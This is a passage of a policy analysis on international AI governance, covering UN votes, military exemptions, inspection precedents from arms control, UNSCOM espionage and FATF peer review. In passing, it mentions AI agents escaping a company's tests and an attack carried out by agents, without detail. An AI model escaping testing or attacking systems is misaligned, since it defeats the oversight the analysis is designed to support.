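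In the UN General Assembly, sponsors have always excluded military uses from their general resolutions on AI. The American-drafted resolution of March 2024 does so. So does a Chinese one on developing countries' access to AI, which passed that July with American support, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. In November 2026, the Assembly's economic committee approved another resolution by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Russia drafted it, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and that it also excludes military uses. The United States, China and Russia have each excluded military uses from their own drafts, though they agree on little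 else about AI at the UN.

### The case for an exemption

Disclosure can do far more harm to an army than to a company. Suppose an army's drones recognise tanks 95 per cent of the time on a clear day but only 60 per cent of the time in fog. An enemy who saw those two figures in a test report would know to attack in fog. A copy of the model would be worse, because the enemy could try thousands of camouflage patterns on it in private until one worked, and the army might not find out until the battle. Even a record of how many chips an army was using could reveal preparations for an operation.

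Supporters also argue that no major power would sign without an exemption, and past agreements support this. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention, which includes such exemptions. The five nuclear-weapon states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on terms that kept inspectors away from their arsenals. A treaty on civilian AI alone could still deal with agents that escape from a company's tests, or with a model that helps a criminal make a pathogen. But an exemption probably wouldn't win over the current US administration, which rejects global governance of civilian AI too.

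These clauses exempt more than the need for secrecy justifies. Secrecy is a good reason to limit what inspectors see of a military system, but a much weaker reason to free the system from a treaty's rules, as the Council of Europe's defence clause does. A government can obey a rule without showing outsiders how, and the laws of war bind armies even in secret operations.

### One model and one data centre for two kinds of user

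Armies increasingly use the same AI as everyone else. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which make most of the leading American models. These companies may adapt a model for classified work, but the adapted version comes from the same expensive training run as the version programmers and hospitals use. If a treaty exempted everything "related to" national security, a government could argue that the training run was exempt too.

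Data centres raise a similar problem. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips perform 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. If a military customer used 30 per cent of the site and inspectors had to ignore its work, about 10<sup>26</sup> operations would go unchecked, enough to train a frontier model as Californian law defines it.

A government could also exploit the exemption by giving a civilian developer a military contract just before an inspection. To escape the EU's AI Act, the developer would have to make the system exclusively military and give up its civilian customers. Under the Council of Europe's clause, the government would only have to say that the work protected its national security.

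The overlap is smaller in practice than these examples suggest, at least in the United States. Cloud companies run the most secret American work in separate data centres with no connection to the public internet. A developer can train its model in an ordinary facility and send a finished copy to the secret one. If it does, inspectors could examine the training and the model before the military received it. An exemption for only military use would then leave a fairly small gap in oversight. The gap would widen if armed forces began to train large models of their own. It may already be wider in China, where the government encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology.

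### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military use of its AI for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The label was designed for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on the armed forces.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

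The majority on the appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The same argument would apply more strongly to an international body that could alter or halt a model the armed forces relied on, but hardly at all to one that could only inspect, because Anthropic never asked to inspect classified work. The dispute is therefore good evidence that Washington protects its power to make decisions about military AI, but little evidence of whether it would accept inspections that left that power intact.

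The finding of retaliation also suggests that the government was partly reacting to a company it disliked, so another administration might have been more flexible. But the case could still discourage other developers from welcoming foreign inspectors, because the Pentagon might treat the inspectors' access as another security risk and stop buying those developers' models.

### Separate talks on military AI

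The laws of war apply to AI weapons, but no treaty deals specifically with them, which weakens the EU's argument that military AI belongs under public international law. Governments discuss military AI mainly at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. Neither endorsed the declaration at the third, in Spain in February 2026. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that tensions between Washington and its European allies made some other countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. A Beijing Daily journalist, cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline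 to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, attributed the American refusal to fear of losing a technical lead, but that does not explain why China, which is behind, also refused.

In 2024, the United States supported the First Committee's first resolution on military AI, which passed by 165 votes to 2, with only North Korea and Russia against (United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*). A year later, the United States joined those two, Burundi and Israel in voting against a similar resolution. The 2025 text encouraged states to study the issue and arranged a three-day meeting, but the American delegation said it risked creating a "global governance regime" with central control of a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

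The table shows what the two countries did on the main occasions in 2025 and 2026.

| Occasion | Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly vote on military AI, December 2025 | Passed, 167 to 5 | Against | Not among the opponents |
| General Assembly vote on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Passed, 118 to 9 | Against | Not among the opponents |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
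| UN exchange of views on military AI, June 2026 | Discussion only | Absent | Took part |
| Talks on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Two more years of talks | Did not block | Did not block |

The vote on nuclear command is the most revealing because it suggests that a state may reject a limit written by others even when it accepts that limit as its own policy. According to the United Nations, the resolution demanded human control over the command and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United States, France and Britain voted against it, although all three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They evidently objected to something other than the basic rule, perhaps to the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons or to the UN making demands about their arsenals.

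The June meeting in Geneva was the first under UN auspices to bring governments and other organisations together on military AI, according to Klare (2026). On 30 October the First Committee adopted a third resolution, with 171 states in favour, which provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use (*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026)). Almost all states support talks, but none of these resolutions creates a binding rule or an inspector.

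Talks on autonomous weapons under a separate treaty on conventional arms have gone on much longer but achieved little more. On 21 November the parties agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The treaty works by consensus, so a single state can stop an agreement.

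The major powers are more willing to support research. This summer the UN Institute for Disarmament Research set up a centre on AI, peace and security with money from all five recognised nuclear powers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The centre is developing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply armies. The United States helps fund the centre even though it stayed away from the June meeting.

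### Three precedents from arms control

Negotiators who wanted to cover military sites could borrow from the nuclear and chemical treaties, which already contain several methods for protecting a state's secrets. These methods give inspectors very different amounts of access.

The United States' Additional Protocol with the IAEA, which took effect in 2009, contains a broad exclusion that lets it withhold access to "activities with direct national security significance" and to any associated places or information. The United States alone decides when the exclusion applies. This does little to hinder nuclear inspectors, because the country is already known to have nuclear weapons and they are not trying to find out whether it is building them. An AI inspectorate would have to look for forbidden training runs in the United States itself, so the same exclusion could keep it out of the sites it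 most needed to inspect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no such exclusion. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, including a military base, and the other state may not refuse. It can protect its secrets through *managed access*, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the team may see. The host may:

- remove sensitive papers and cover equipment;
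- log computers off;
- limit chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present;
- have inspectors choose a sample of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

If the host of a challenge inspection keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Around 1990, British officials rehearsed these inspections at their own military sites and concluded that they could admit inspectors even to sensitive ones. But no member has demanded a challenge inspection, so the system has not been tested in a real dispute.

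The law that the United States passed in 1998 to carry out the convention withdrew some of the country's concessions. It lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. It also contains the Senate's ban on sending samples to foreign laboratories. If other countries claimed the same powers, an inspector could neither enter a suspicious base nor have an independent laboratory examine a suspicious sample.

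| | Additional Protocol | Managed access | US law of 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state may withhold | Activities, places and information | Sensitive details at a site | A whole inspection, and samples from others |
| Who decides | The United States | The host and inspectors, by negotiation | The president on inspections; the law bars export of samples |
| Duty to offer other evidence | No | Yes | No |

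### Which design suits a shared data centre

Managed access would transfer best to data centres. If a data centre had one hall for ordinary customers and another for the armed forces, inspectors could examine the first under the usual rules. In the second, staff would log off the computers and cover any labels that identified a project. Inspectors would then pick racks at random, count the chips and check the cables between them. If the armed forces refused access to some racks, they would have to provide other evidence, such as power readings, that those racks had not been used in a large training run.

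Under this arrangement, inspectors could determine whether the hall was capable of a forbidden training run without learning what the army used it for. But they could not tell whether a military model had a forbidden ability, because that would require querying the model. Managed access therefore suits a limit on computation much better than a limit on what models can do.

An exemption also requires the operator to keep military and other work on separate chips. Data centres save money by moving jobs to whichever chips are free, but a cover can't hide only some of the work on a chip. Suppose the army needs 20,000 chips at its busiest but only 8,000 on average. If it has its own hall, an average of 12,000 chips will be idle, and at $30,000 each they cost $360 million. That is a lot for one site, but armed forces often pay for separate facilities anyway to protect their secrets.

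The American ban on exporting chemical samples would also work fairly well for AI, as a rule that model weights never leave the country. It would hinder AI inspections less than chemical ones if the two sides could build a testing facility they both trusted inside the host state. The president's right to refuse inspections and the exclusion in the Additional Protocol would work badly for AI. If the United States could keep inspectors out of any shared data centre by citing national security, China would insist on the same right, and neither could monitor the other's most important projects.

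Governments that refused to let inspectors into military halls could still limit the size of the exemption, as they do for nuclear submarines. Under the standard IAEA agreement, a state without nuclear weapons may remove nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows that military use. The state must tell the agency the amount and type of material removed, but need not reveal anything classified about the submarine.

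An AI treaty could similarly let each state exempt a fixed number of chips. At the speed used in the earlier example, 5,000 chips would perform about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, which is below California's threshold for a frontier model. Negotiators would have to lower the limit as chips became faster, and inspectors would need a way to confirm that states stayed within it, such as checking deliveries at the gate.

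The Pentagon would probably find 5,000 chips far too few. A larger allowance might be safe if the exempt chips were split into small groups, with links between the groups too slow for training large new models. The armed forces would then have to keep buying models that companies had trained in data centres open to inspectors.

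## Whether international bodies can be trusted to be neutral and secure

Governments distrust international bodies because other states may outvote them, the staff may be biased, secrets may leak, and a body's mandate may expand. A government that let inspectors into its data centres would want to know who they worked for, who else could read their reports, and who could change their instructions later. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others; a fairer voting rule, for example, would not prevent espionage.

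### Two votes on AI at the UN

In November 2026, the UN General Assembly's economic committee, the Second Committee, approved a Russian-drafted text on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. These figures come from a UN press release of 25 November, *Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade*, which EconoTimes summarises. Kommersant counts 42 abstentions. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and says that human rights must be protected throughout the life of an AI system. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

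The opponents gave different reasons. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural.

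Only the American objection concerns the text's treatment of AI. The British objection, that there was no consensus, is slightly circular because Britain helped prevent one. Still, only 43 per cent of participating states voted in favour, which is a weak basis for speaking on behalf of the world.

Russia replied that its text did not duplicate anything. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the supporters wanted to build their digital future without a few states and corporations dictating to them, and accused Western governments of trying to delay important decisions. Mexico and Zambia fitted neither side's account. Mexico voted in favour but asked the others to respect the mandates of the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

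An American official who fears being outvoted could point to this vote, but a fixed anti-Western majority can't explain both this result and the February vote on the scientific panel. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as The Republic reported, whereas in November many of them lost alongside the United States. Neither vote obliged the United States to do anything.

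### Who sits on the scientific panel

The panel's founding resolution passed by consensus in August 2025 (Spain's Foreign Ministry, *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel*, 2025). Six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the members. "With sovereignty in mind", its delegate strongly objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She objected to the panel's existence, and the published account includes no American objection to any particular member.

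The rules for choosing members of the UN's scientific panel on AI are meant to prevent capture. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms. More than 2,600 people applied, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two nominations from the United States, the most the nationality cap allows, even though the United States objected more than any other country.

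The cap works less well against companies. Oweke points out in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the forty members have their main jobs at big American technology firms. A Canadian who works for a Californian company counts toward Canada's limit, not America's. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that nearly everyone wanted to protect the panel from these firms. But governments disagreed about how much influence they should have themselves. Developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and richer countries strongly opposed any such link.

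Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who it said helped to manage a leading state-owned bank and had close links with other Russian institutions. Disclosure rules can reveal such connections but do not set out when they should disqualify someone. The Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so Ukraine could abstain but could not reject that expert alone.

A biased inspector could do more damage than a biased member of an advisory panel. The panel member's 39 colleagues read the same published research, which limits the damage, but an inspector can see things that nobody else can check.

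### American eavesdropping in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for forbidden weapons. Iraqi officials used radios to direct the hiding of weapons, so inspectors had a legitimate reason to listen to their radio traffic. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial equipment that recorded the coded messages of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that they delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States.

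The people who hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings were useful for more than disarmament. Scott Ritter, who led the team working on Iraqi concealment, said his colleagues threw away anything they learned about Hussein's personal safety. In an article reproduced by Global Policy Forum, Ritter said the UN controlled the operation until March 1998, when the United States pressed British and Israeli intelligence to stop helping and took it over. According to unnamed sources in The Irish Times' *UN must \`act firmly' on US spy charges*, a new device that year sent intercepted messages by satellite to America's National Security Agency, which passed some of them back to UNSCOM.

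Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that by January 1999 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped gather intelligence for American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. In March Gellman described another operation, in which American spies used the UN's remote monitoring cameras as cover. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that, unlike the first operation, this one took place without UNSCOM's knowledge and collected information that had nothing to do with forbidden weapons.

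The evidence is stronger for the interception operation than for the cameras. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the coded messages, while the story about the cameras relied on unnamed officials and documents. A White House spokesman would not discuss whether UNSCOM had been told about the operations, but said that everything the United States did was meant to support it (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

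The revelations made it harder to send UNSCOM's inspectors back to Iraq, which had already shut them out in December 1998, after American and British air strikes. Iraq could now say that its old complaints about spies had been justified. An article published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) argued that the revelations killed UNSCOM, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Iraq had shut out the inspectors first. France wanted a new system that did not depend on officials lent by governments, according to RFE/RL, while Russia and China wanted UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, replaced.

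UNSCOM relied on national intelligence agencies to interpret what it collected, which gave those agencies control of the material. An AI inspectorate could become dependent in the same way. If it recorded the power use of a Chinese data centre but had no specialists to interpret the readings, it might send them to CAISI, which would then know more about the data centre than the inspectorate did. As with the cameras, the monitoring equipment could also be used for spying. A second sensor could easily be hidden inside one that monitors a chip's power supply, so the host would have to be able to take apart a random sample of the devices.

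### Complaints, pressure and unwelcome findings

Iran has complained of leaks from the IAEA. Outsiders find such complaints hard to judge, because a state that wants fewer inspections has a reason to allege leaks even if none occurred. But the Iraqi government had the same motive when it called inspectors spies, and it was at least partly right. A confidential report can also leak from a government that received it rather than from the agency that wrote it. In that case, sending governments a shorter report would help, but vetting inspectors more strictly would not.

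Governments can also pressure an agency through its director. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, lost its director in 2002 under political pressure. A director who can be voted out has a reason to avoid offending any government that could gather the votes, and the inspectors will notice that the last director was removed. A fixed term that only a very large majority could cut short would help, but it would also make a bad director hard to remove.

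International bodies sometimes tell powerful members what they don't want to hear. In 2006, the Committee against Torture called on the United States to close Guantánamo Bay. The UN's AI panel published a brief on the attack by OpenAI's agents within months of its appointment, even though some of its members came from American technology firms. But neither body needed permission to enter a building. An inspectorate that criticised the United States or China would have to ask the same government for access the following year, so its independence would be harder to maintain.

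### How a mandate can grow

The "drift" towards global governance that Kratsios warned of could happen through the process set out in the resolution that created the panel and the Dialogue. The resolution instructs the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. At that review, in its session opening in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether and how the panel and the Dialogue continue.

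Each step is voluntary, and the last could just as easily shrink the institutions as enlarge them. In November the EU complained that Russia had tried to influence a later stage too early, probably meaning this process. Governments that distrust each other will therefore fight over a text that looks harmless if they expect it to shape the next one.

Officials have their own reasons to want bigger mandates. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for shrinking donations by lobbying governments to strengthen their mandates at other agencies' expense and by giving self-serving advice about the rules. Oweke is a former negotiator for one side, but governments acted as if they believed something similar when they limited the UN's role in the panel to administrative support and refused to give that job to its technology office alone.

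### Voting rules and what they would block

The table compares four voting rules by applying each to the two votes of 2026, although some governments would surely have voted differently under a different rule.

| Rule | Panel appointments (117 to 2) | Russian text (79 to 57) |
|---|---|---|
| More votes for than against | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds of votes for and against | Passes | Fails |
| Majority of all 193 members | Passes | Fails |
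| Majority that includes the United States and China | Fails | Fails |

A two-thirds rule, which WAICO also uses when its members can't reach consensus, would have stopped the Russian text, because only 58 per cent of the votes for and against were in favour. Such a rule would protect a large minority of states, but not a country that stood almost alone, as the United States did in February. Only a veto, or something close to it, would have let Washington stop the panel.

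Weighted voting gives some states more votes than others. Computing power is an obvious basis for allocating votes on AI, but using it would be absurd because the United States has most of it and could pass anything by itself, even if China objected.

A double majority would require agreement from most states and from the owners of most computing power. The United States could then block any decision on its own but not pass one, while China would need help from others even to block one. China would presumably refuse to join unless it also had a veto.

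If both countries had a veto, the body could never rule against either of them, even if its inspectors had found a secret training run. Governments could reduce this problem by voting on the rules and the budget but not on the findings. On the climate panel, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of reports. This keeps them involved, but a cycle of assessments takes six to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The AI panel publishes every year without asking governments to approve its text, but no government has to accept what it writes.

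### Staff that a suspicious state could accept

A right to refuse individual inspectors would give a state like Ukraine a better option than abstaining. It could keep out an inspector it thought was too close to the Russian government and admit the rest of the team.

A state might use its right to refuse inspectors to exclude the most capable ones. Suppose an agency has 60 inspectors, of whom only six know how to test a model by retraining it. A state that may refuse one inspector in ten without giving reasons could refuse those six and avoid the test. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply separately to each speciality, and the agency would have to pay for more specialists than it otherwise needed.

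Secondment, in which governments lend their own officials to an agency, is cheap, brings in skills quickly, and gives each government someone inside whom it trusts. The drawback, as UNSCOM showed, is that an official who will return to a ministry or an intelligence service serves both that employer and the agency. France's proposal to stop using officials on loan would have solved this problem, but an AI agency that did the same would have to hire its own experts, and most people who can test a frontier model work for the companies that build them. The agency could require recruits to stay away from those companies for two years after leaving, but fewer people would then apply.

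One compromise is to put an American and a Chinese official on every team, so that neither could copy a file without the other seeing. But companies would then show both only what the more restricted official may see, as they might with mixed teams under export laws.

Restricting membership to a few states seems a simpler way to keep secrets, since fewer governments would see each report, but members could still spy on each other. Under the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence, the executive council would start with just the United States and China, so each would share the body with the rival it most fears. In Iraq, too, the state that eavesdropped through UNSCOM was a leading member of the Security Council, which had created UNSCOM, so no plausible restriction on membership would have kept it out. Excluded states would also have no say in the decisions.

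Limiting the number of people who see a secret would protect it better than limiting the number of members. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working for a rival, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is a spy is 18 per cent if 200 people see the secret, and 2 per cent if 20 do. The real odds are unknown, and intelligence services choose whom to recruit, but the risk rises with the number of people who have access, whatever the starting figure.

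### The price of a narrow mandate

The scientific panel has a very narrow mandate. It can only summarise research on non-military AI, and its future is open to review within two years of its appointment. This narrow mandate also means that it has to rely on what companies and researchers choose to publish.

These limits did not satisfy the United States, which allowed the resolution to pass and then voted against the people appointed under it. A narrow mandate may therefore reassure governments that worry about one power but do little to reassure a government that thinks the UN should leave the subject alone. Frequent reviews also have a disadvantage, because a panel that needs the Assembly's approval to continue has a reason to please the majority.

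The useful limits on an inspectorate would restrict the equipment it may examine and the questions it may ask, and any change to them would need the consent of every state it inspects. But those limits would then quickly go out of date. If developers found a way to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, any one state could stop inspectors from lowering the computing threshold for inspection.

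### Conduct that would reduce the distrust

An international body can be misused for years without a scandal, though such a record would reassure many governments. The American eavesdropping in Iraq went on intermittently for nearly three years before newspapers reported it, and for most of that time the only sign outsiders had that anything was wrong was Iraq's own claims.

Governments could test an agency's security by giving it dummy files that look confidential, with small differences between the copies that different officials receive. If a rival obtained a file, the differences would show whose copy it was. If no leaks were found among 300 files, governments could be 95 per cent confident that the agency leaked fewer than one in a hundred, as long as spies could not tell the dummies from real files and the owner could find out what a rival had obtained. The second condition is hard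 to meet, because a rival that has stolen something useful will keep quiet about it. The test would still catch careless officials and those who talk to journalists.

Neutrality is harder to measure, and counting how often the panel criticises each country's companies would be unfair. American companies have disclosed several accidents involving their agents. If Chinese companies disclosed fewer, an impartial panel would criticise American companies more often because it knew about more of their accidents. The panel could publish its criteria for choosing incidents before the next one happens, then ask the same questions about a Chinese developer as it asked about OpenAI. The founding resolution left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. When the Assembly appointed the members, the British delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements,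 and to make those procedures public.

An AI agency would also need somebody to inspect it. The UN's small Joint Inspection Unit investigates agencies across the UN system. In February, the Assembly appointed an American to the unit without a vote, at the same meeting where the United States opposed the AI panel. The United States evidently accepts some international inspection when the UN is being inspected. A similar unit could review an AI agency's security and publish its findings.

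In 1999 Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekeus, all said they had known nothing about the spying behind the cameras. They may well have been telling the truth, but if so, a member state had deceived the inspectorate for years. An AI agency would give other states much better evidence of its independence than such denials if it discovered an operation like this itself, named the government responsible and told the state that had been spied on, especially if the government responsible was one of its main funders.

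## Peer review between states as a substitute for inspection

Governments that would refuse to admit international inspectors often let officials from other governments review their work. In a *mutual evaluation*, experts from several states study how well another state follows rules that all of them have accepted. They write a report and later check whether that state has acted on it. Each state takes a turn being reviewed.

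A mutual evaluation is much less intrusive than an inspection. The state decides which documents to show and can black out parts of them, so it keeps most of its secrets. The reviewers can recommend a new law but cannot order anyone to pass it. They also work for governments that will face the same review, which gives them a reason to be fair, or at least lenient. For AI, such a review could examine how a government supervises its developers without anyone inspecting a model.

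### How the Financial Action Task Force reviews a country

The most developed system of this kind belongs to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its 40 recommendations now also cover the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China are members, according to FATF (2026), while Russia has been suspended since 2023. Nine regional bodies run similar reviews of most other countries.

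Reviewers assess both *technical compliance*, which is whether a country has the laws and institutions that the recommendations call for, and *effectiveness*, which is whether those laws and institutions work. They judge effectiveness against 11 outcomes. A country that copied a model law but never prosecuted anyone would do well on technical compliance and badly on effectiveness.

The procedures that FATF (2022) published for its current round of reviews have seven main steps:

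1. Seven months before the visit, the country describes its laws and its main risks. Three months later it sends evidence that the laws work. The country has to prove its own case.
2. FATF's president confirms a team of five or six experts, mostly officials of other members, who sign a confidentiality agreement. Other governments report how well the country has cooperated with them.
3. The team checks the laws on paper and sends the country a draft to correct.
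4. The team visits for about three weeks. It can ask to see bankers or lawyers without an official in the room. The host provides an office and has to prevent anyone from bugging it.
5. The team drafts a report with ratings. The country comments on two drafts, and outside reviewers check that the ratings are consistent with earlier reports.
6. All the members discuss the report for three or four hours. They can change it only by consensus, so the country cannot remove a bad rating by itself.
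7. FATF publishes the report with a list of the main things to fix, normally within three years.

The United States has just been through a peer review by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). In March 2026 the evaluators met an estate lawyer at the Treasury to discuss who owns trusts and similar arrangements (Wiggin and Dana, *FATF Task Force Engages with Treasury on U.S. Mutual Evaluation Review*, 2026). The report, published on 1 December, describes a mature and highly capable financial system with gaps in corporate transparency and in the regulation of professionals outside finance, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026).

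The ratings determine how closely FATF follows a country afterwards. Any one of the triggers in a row of the table is enough.

| Follow-up | Triggers | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | None of those below | The country reports on itself after three years |
| Enhanced | Non-compliant on one recommendation; partially compliant on five, or on one of six core ones; low effectiveness on one outcome; or moderate on six | Experts from other states analyse its progress after three years |
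| Possible listing | Non-compliant or only partially compliant on 15 recommendations, or on three of the core ones; low effectiveness on six outcomes; or low or moderate on nine, with at least two low | The country has a year to improve before FATF considers naming it publicly |

If a country in the last row has not done enough after its year, FATF agrees a new plan with it and adds the country to the grey list, a public list of countries under increased monitoring. A country that will not cooperate can end up on the blacklist, and FATF can call on governments to take countermeasures against it. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the blacklist now. A country that stays out of the system or blocks publication of its report also becomes a candidate for listing.

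### What listing costs a country

Banks react to grey-listing even though it doesn't forbid any transactions. After FATF updated its lists in October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau told American banks to consider the updated lists when reviewing their policies (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)). A bank that must run extra checks on every payment from a country may decide that serving customers there is not worth the effort.

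Kida and Paetzold (2021), two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a quarter would receive $7.6 billion less from abroad in that quarter. The estimate is based on data from 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017.

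*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer study from the Inter-American Development Bank, puts the fall at only 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Its estimate is lower partly because it tries to isolate the effect of publishing the decision, leaving out anything banks did earlier in anticipation. It also finds that only 40 to 70 per cent of the effect reverses after a country leaves the list. The size of the penalty is uncertain, since some older studies found hardly any effect, but the two studies with the richest sets of controls both find a penalty.

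Neither study shows that listing reduces money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge this, and they cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. A government with a year to avoid the list can pass a law, but training enough prosecutors takes longer. FATF began to rate effectiveness in 2013 partly to discourage superficial compliance.

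Critics also complain of unequal treatment. Before the American report appeared, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the United States would ever be grey-listed. FATF members can be, as Türkiye and South Africa have been, but the United States was non-compliant or partially compliant on only eight recommendations in 2024, well short of 15. Banks also seem unlikely to avoid New York as they avoid Kampala, since the penalty works largely because banks everywhere want access to dollars. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the loss of inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

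The American record therefore gives a fair idea of what peer review can do to a state that has little to fear from being put on a FATF list. In 2016 FATF judged the United States non-compliant on knowing who really owns companies. Congress passed a law in 2021 that made most small companies report their owners, and in 2024 FATF raised the rating to largely compliant (FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024)). In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which were nearly all of those the law covered. FATF's new report gives the country a low rating for effectiveness on ownership and puts it in enhanced follow-up, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026). American police forces and banks had wanted the law too, so the review was only part of the reason it passed, and the review could not stop a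 new administration from undoing most of it.

### A weaker review and a stronger one

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, each member writes a report on its nuclear power stations every three years. Other members send written questions and discuss the answers in Vienna. The review includes no reactor visits or ratings, and the discussion of each country's report is confidential.

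Japan took part in these meetings for more than a decade before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the Fukushima plant's tsunami defences were far too low. After the disaster, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require members to upgrade old reactors. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

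The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a tougher review of compliance with its convention against bribing foreign officials. Experts from two member countries visit a third and question its prosecutors about individual cases. The other members can adopt the resulting report over that country's objections, and the OECD publishes it.

Peer review by the OECD put pressure on Britain to reform its bribery laws. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into the arms company BAE Systems over sales to Saudi Arabia. In 2008 the OECD's reviewers published a harsh report on the country's outdated bribery laws and warned that British companies might face extra checks from business partners. Parliament passed a strict new law in 2010. British campaigners and lawyers had wanted reform for years, but the review gave them an official document to quote. Results elsewhere have been more mixed, and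 in 2022 Transparency International found active enforcement against bribery in only two of 47 exporting countries.

| | Nuclear safety | Foreign bribery | Money laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by reviewers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Criticism of a named country | Confidential | Published | Published, with ratings |
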